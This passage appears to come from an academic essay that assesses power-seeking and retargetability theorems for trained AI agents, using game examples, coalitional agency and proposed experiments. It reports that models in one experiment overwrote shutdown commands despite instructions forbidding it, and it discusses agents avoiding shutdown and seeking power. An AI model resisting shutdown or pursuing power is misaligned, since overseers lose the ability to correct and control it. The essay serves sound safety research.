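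Suppose that training Pac-Man on rewards of 10, 5 and 0 always gives him two members. One values each ending at its reward, and the other values it at 10 minus its reward. The endings therefore give the two members utilities of (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10). If he can't randomize, the maximin rule makes him pick (5, 5), so he never picks the ending with the highest reward. But permuting the rewards also permutes both members' utilities, so he still reaches a fruit under four of the six permutations.

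Now suppose the second member values the ghost at 10 and the fruits at 0, regardless of the reward. Pac-Man then dies in the four deals that give the ghost a reward of 5 or 10. In the other two deals, all three endings tie. If neither member's goals depended on the reward, Pac-Man would do the same thing in every deal.

Training on one reward can produce more than one goal. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also came to value collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A different reward would presumably have given it a different second goal, in which case both goals would be retargetable.

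### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli analyze a harder case, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They ask whether the player leaves the first room within 1,000 steps.

Their first player can bring about any screen reachable at step 1,000, and picks the one with the highest reward. Let B be the screens a player can see only after leaving the room, and A the rest. If the reward can give any number to any screen, the permutations of the reward that lead the player to choose a screen in B outnumber those that lead it to choose one in A by a factor of the size of B divided by the size of A, rounded down. For example, with 1,000 screens in A and a million in B, the factor would be 1,000. A player might also leave, come back and finish on a screen in A, which would make leaving more common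 than this count suggests.

No practical system searches through every screen. The deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game in published experiments. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key, which the player needs to get out of the room. DQN therefore never receives a reward for collecting items. Training is the same whatever values the designers give to keys and swords, so no permutation of those values gets DQN out of the room.

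A better explorer is different. Suppose a learner can also find its way around the next three rooms. In the first room it can finish with nothing or with one key, and by leaving it can finish with a sword, with or without a key. All the items have positive values, and no two are equal. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if this learner stays, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values makes the sword worth more, so the learner goes to fetch it. One swap reverses every decision to stay, which gives a factor of 1. (A perfect maximizer would never stay, since it could have both items. The argument is useful for learners that settle for one.)

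They prove the result for the player that can reach any screen, but the argument about the key and the sword is only semi-formal. They also prove retargetability for one simple learner, which tries five opening moves over 100 trials and then sticks with the one it rates highest. If it experiments on 10 per cent of trials, their bound gives it at least a 92 per cent chance of finding the best move. It therefore favours the four moves other than "down" by a factor of 4.

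Extending the argument from games to advanced AI is speculative, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge. They suppose that highly capable agents may pursue goals represented inside them, and that different rewards would instil different goals. If so, most reward settings would train policies that seek power. They also speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. This seems plausible, since people want training methods that work for many tasks, but it is a claim about which algorithms people will build.

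### Rewards built from a few features

Designers rarely give every screen its own reward. They usually add up the values of a few features, such as the items in the player's inventory. Raising the value of a sword then raises the reward of every screen that shows one, so with four kinds of item there are only 24 permutations of the values, however many screens there are.

The guaranteed factor also shrinks. By leaving the first room, the player can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The key's value can be swapped with the value of any of these three items, so the factor is 3 instead of 1,000. Turner and Tadepalli state this result for any four values, but the last line of their proof covers only positive ones. With a single feature, there would be no values to permute.

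Some of a system's tendencies may not depend on the reward's features. Turner and Tadepalli note that without any reward signal, learned policies tend to stay in the first room. They therefore exclude the reward that values all four items at zero, since permuting those values changes nothing. A coalition member that preferred to keep still would be similar, because permuting the values of keys and swords would not change its goal.

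Features also help to answer an objection of Thorstad's. He imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most permutations favour going there. Accepting this result would mean that agents are easy to make harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states equally, but that reply abandons counting states, which the argument that agents avoid shutdown relies on.

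If reward depends on features, a defender of the theorem can give the second reply without giving up the whole argument. Sheep-counting states with the same features then count once, as do the thousands of screens showing the same inventory. But the factor of 1,000 came from treating all those screens as separate goals, so this reply undermines it. The defender has to say which outcomes training can make a system value differently, and count only those.

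### Will trained systems be coalitions?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, expects intelligent agents to be composite. He thinks conflicts within a mind resemble conflicts within a company or a country, and that any goal that can learn will develop ways of winning or avoiding conflicts with other goals. His theory, coalitional agency, describes an agent as a group of subagents that compete and cooperate under rules they settled on.

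Ngo argues that these rules probably won't amount to maximizing a weighted sum. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to one of them, or is indifferent to who gets it. They could toss a coin, but the loser would want to back out. Ngo therefore looks for procedures in which nobody gains by lying. For choosing between values, he favours some form of voting. He discusses a random ballot, which is another name for the random dictator, so the extension to profiles covers it.

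Ngo's theory also gives a reason to expect some goals to stay fixed. He thinks agents will try to protect their existing goals, and that a subagent with early influence could keep it as the others become more intelligent. If so, changing the reward late in training would affect only the newer goals.

One objection to this account is that if Alice really values cake in proportion to its amount, she will trade her share for an even chance of slightly more than double it. More generally, agents that merge without wasting anything end up maximizing a weighted sum of their utility functions, perhaps after a coin toss to decide the weights, so Theorem A.13 would cover the merged agent. Ngo answers that such a merger requires more trust than the parties are likely to have, and that they can't easily check each other's goals if those goals are encoded in a neural network.

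Another objection is that developers train a language model as a single system, so its parts may not relate to one another as separate agents do. Ngo concedes that the idea of subagents understanding their situation well enough to bargain is speculative. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, might also change the subagents' goals regardless of any agreement between them.

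### What power is good for, and what agents do

Arguments for instrumental convergence often move from the claim that power would help with most goals to the claim that most agents would pursue it. Thorstad calls these claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. He says the second doesn't follow from the first, because an agent with several goals may refuse to rob a bank for money, as he would. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he makes the same point about self-preservation, which can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole.

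Whether having several goals protects against robbery depends on how the agent combines them. Suppose an agent can either stay honest or rob a bank and spend the money in one of nine ways, which makes ten possible outcomes. One goal, called scruples, values honesty at 1 and every robbery outcome at 0, whatever the reward. The other goal assigns the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 to the ten outcomes, in an order that depends on the reward. Scruples have a weight of ¼ in the combination rules that use weights. The table shows how many of every ten permutations of the other goal's values make robbery more likely than honesty.

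| Rule | Certain outcomes only | Any lottery allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 9 | 9 |
| Weighted sum | 6 | 6 |
| Nash product, disagreement at 0 | 0 | 4, and 1 tie |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimous consent, honesty as status quo | 0 | 0 |

Thorstad's point holds best under rules that let one goal block the others. Under a random dictator rule, scruples determine the choice a quarter of the time and have no effect otherwise. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on other goals can outweigh them. Under the Nash product, the protection again depends on where the zero point of the utility scale is set. If the utility function for scruples assigned 0.5 to robbery and 1.5 to honesty, the agent would rob the bank in six permutations out of ten, even without lotteries. Unanimous consent protects honesty only while honesty is the status quo.

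All of this assumes that scruples stay fixed. If a different reward would have rearranged both goals together and outcomes are certain, an agent with several goals is no safer than an agent with one. The weighted sum, the Nash product and maximin would then each choose robbery in nine out of ten permutations.

Thorstad thinks language models have something like scruples. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, citing the harm. His instruction changed the model's stated goal but did not remove its other concerns.

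This is weak evidence, since a model's answers to hypothetical questions may not match its actions. It also concerns a change in instructions rather than in reward. The model's scruples came from its training, and different rewards might have produced a model without them.

Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing some power from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. Permutation counts don't show whether an agent would pursue that much power, because they record which set the agent favours, not how much harm it would accept to reach it.

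### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't choose a reward by permuting values among outcomes. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doubts that he could easily have had the reverse values. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he might do to her creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime.

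Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They define the training-compatible goal set as the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these goals. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

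Training might leave the count unchanged. Suppose Pac-Man never encountered the ghost, the cherry or the apple in training. All six ways of assigning the three values to them are then compatible with his training, and four of the six favour a fruit. If training had fixed the ghost's value, we could no longer swap it with a fruit's. How far the argument applies therefore depends on how much the new situation differs from those in training. Tarsney cautions in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence.

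The same reasoning extends to coalitions. If training does not determine any member's values for the new outcomes, any joint permutation of those values is also compatible with training, and the extension to profiles applies under its usual conditions. But different coalitions can produce the same good record in training. An agent that never stole may have had strong scruples or may never have had a chance to gain from stealing, and the difference would show only once it could gain.

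Turner himself has reservations about applying the theorems to trained agents. A footnote in the 2022 paper says that reward changes how a network generalizes but doesn't ensure that the network tries to maximize reward in new situations. He has since said that the mistake of assuming otherwise is much stronger in the 2021 paper, and he added disclaimers to it. He now considers the focus on optimal policies a distraction for alignment research and thinks the usual worries about utility maximization are subtly misguided. He still values the 2022 theorem, which he thinks might apply to realistic agents and training processes.

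His main reservation doesn't count against retargetability. The Pac-Man that always chose the ending with the middle reward wasn't maximizing reward either, yet permuting the rewards changed which ending it chose, as the theorem requires. It is still uncertain whether training responds to permuted rewards in such an orderly way.

### What would test this?

Existing experiments on power-seeking mostly don't test retargetability, which would require changing what models were trained to value and seeing whether their behaviour changed with it. For example, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which models solving a series of maths problems were asked partway through to shut themselves down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. This shows that models sometimes resist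 shutdown while working on a task, but the experiment didn't vary what they were trained to value.

The experiments on POST come closer, since Cullen and colleagues trained the same models on two kinds of reward and found that the reward affected how often the models gave something up to influence shutdown. But one reward wasn't a permutation of the other, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would behave if trained on most permutations of a reward.

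A direct test could use a game like Montezuma's Revenge, with four items that are equally easy to find. Researchers would train a new network on each of the 24 ways of assigning four values to the items, then count how many networks leave the first room. To find out whether all of a network's goals had changed, they could retrain it with a different item valued highest, then let it choose between that item and the one previously valued highest. A network that kept choosing the old item would have a goal that retraining hadn't changed.
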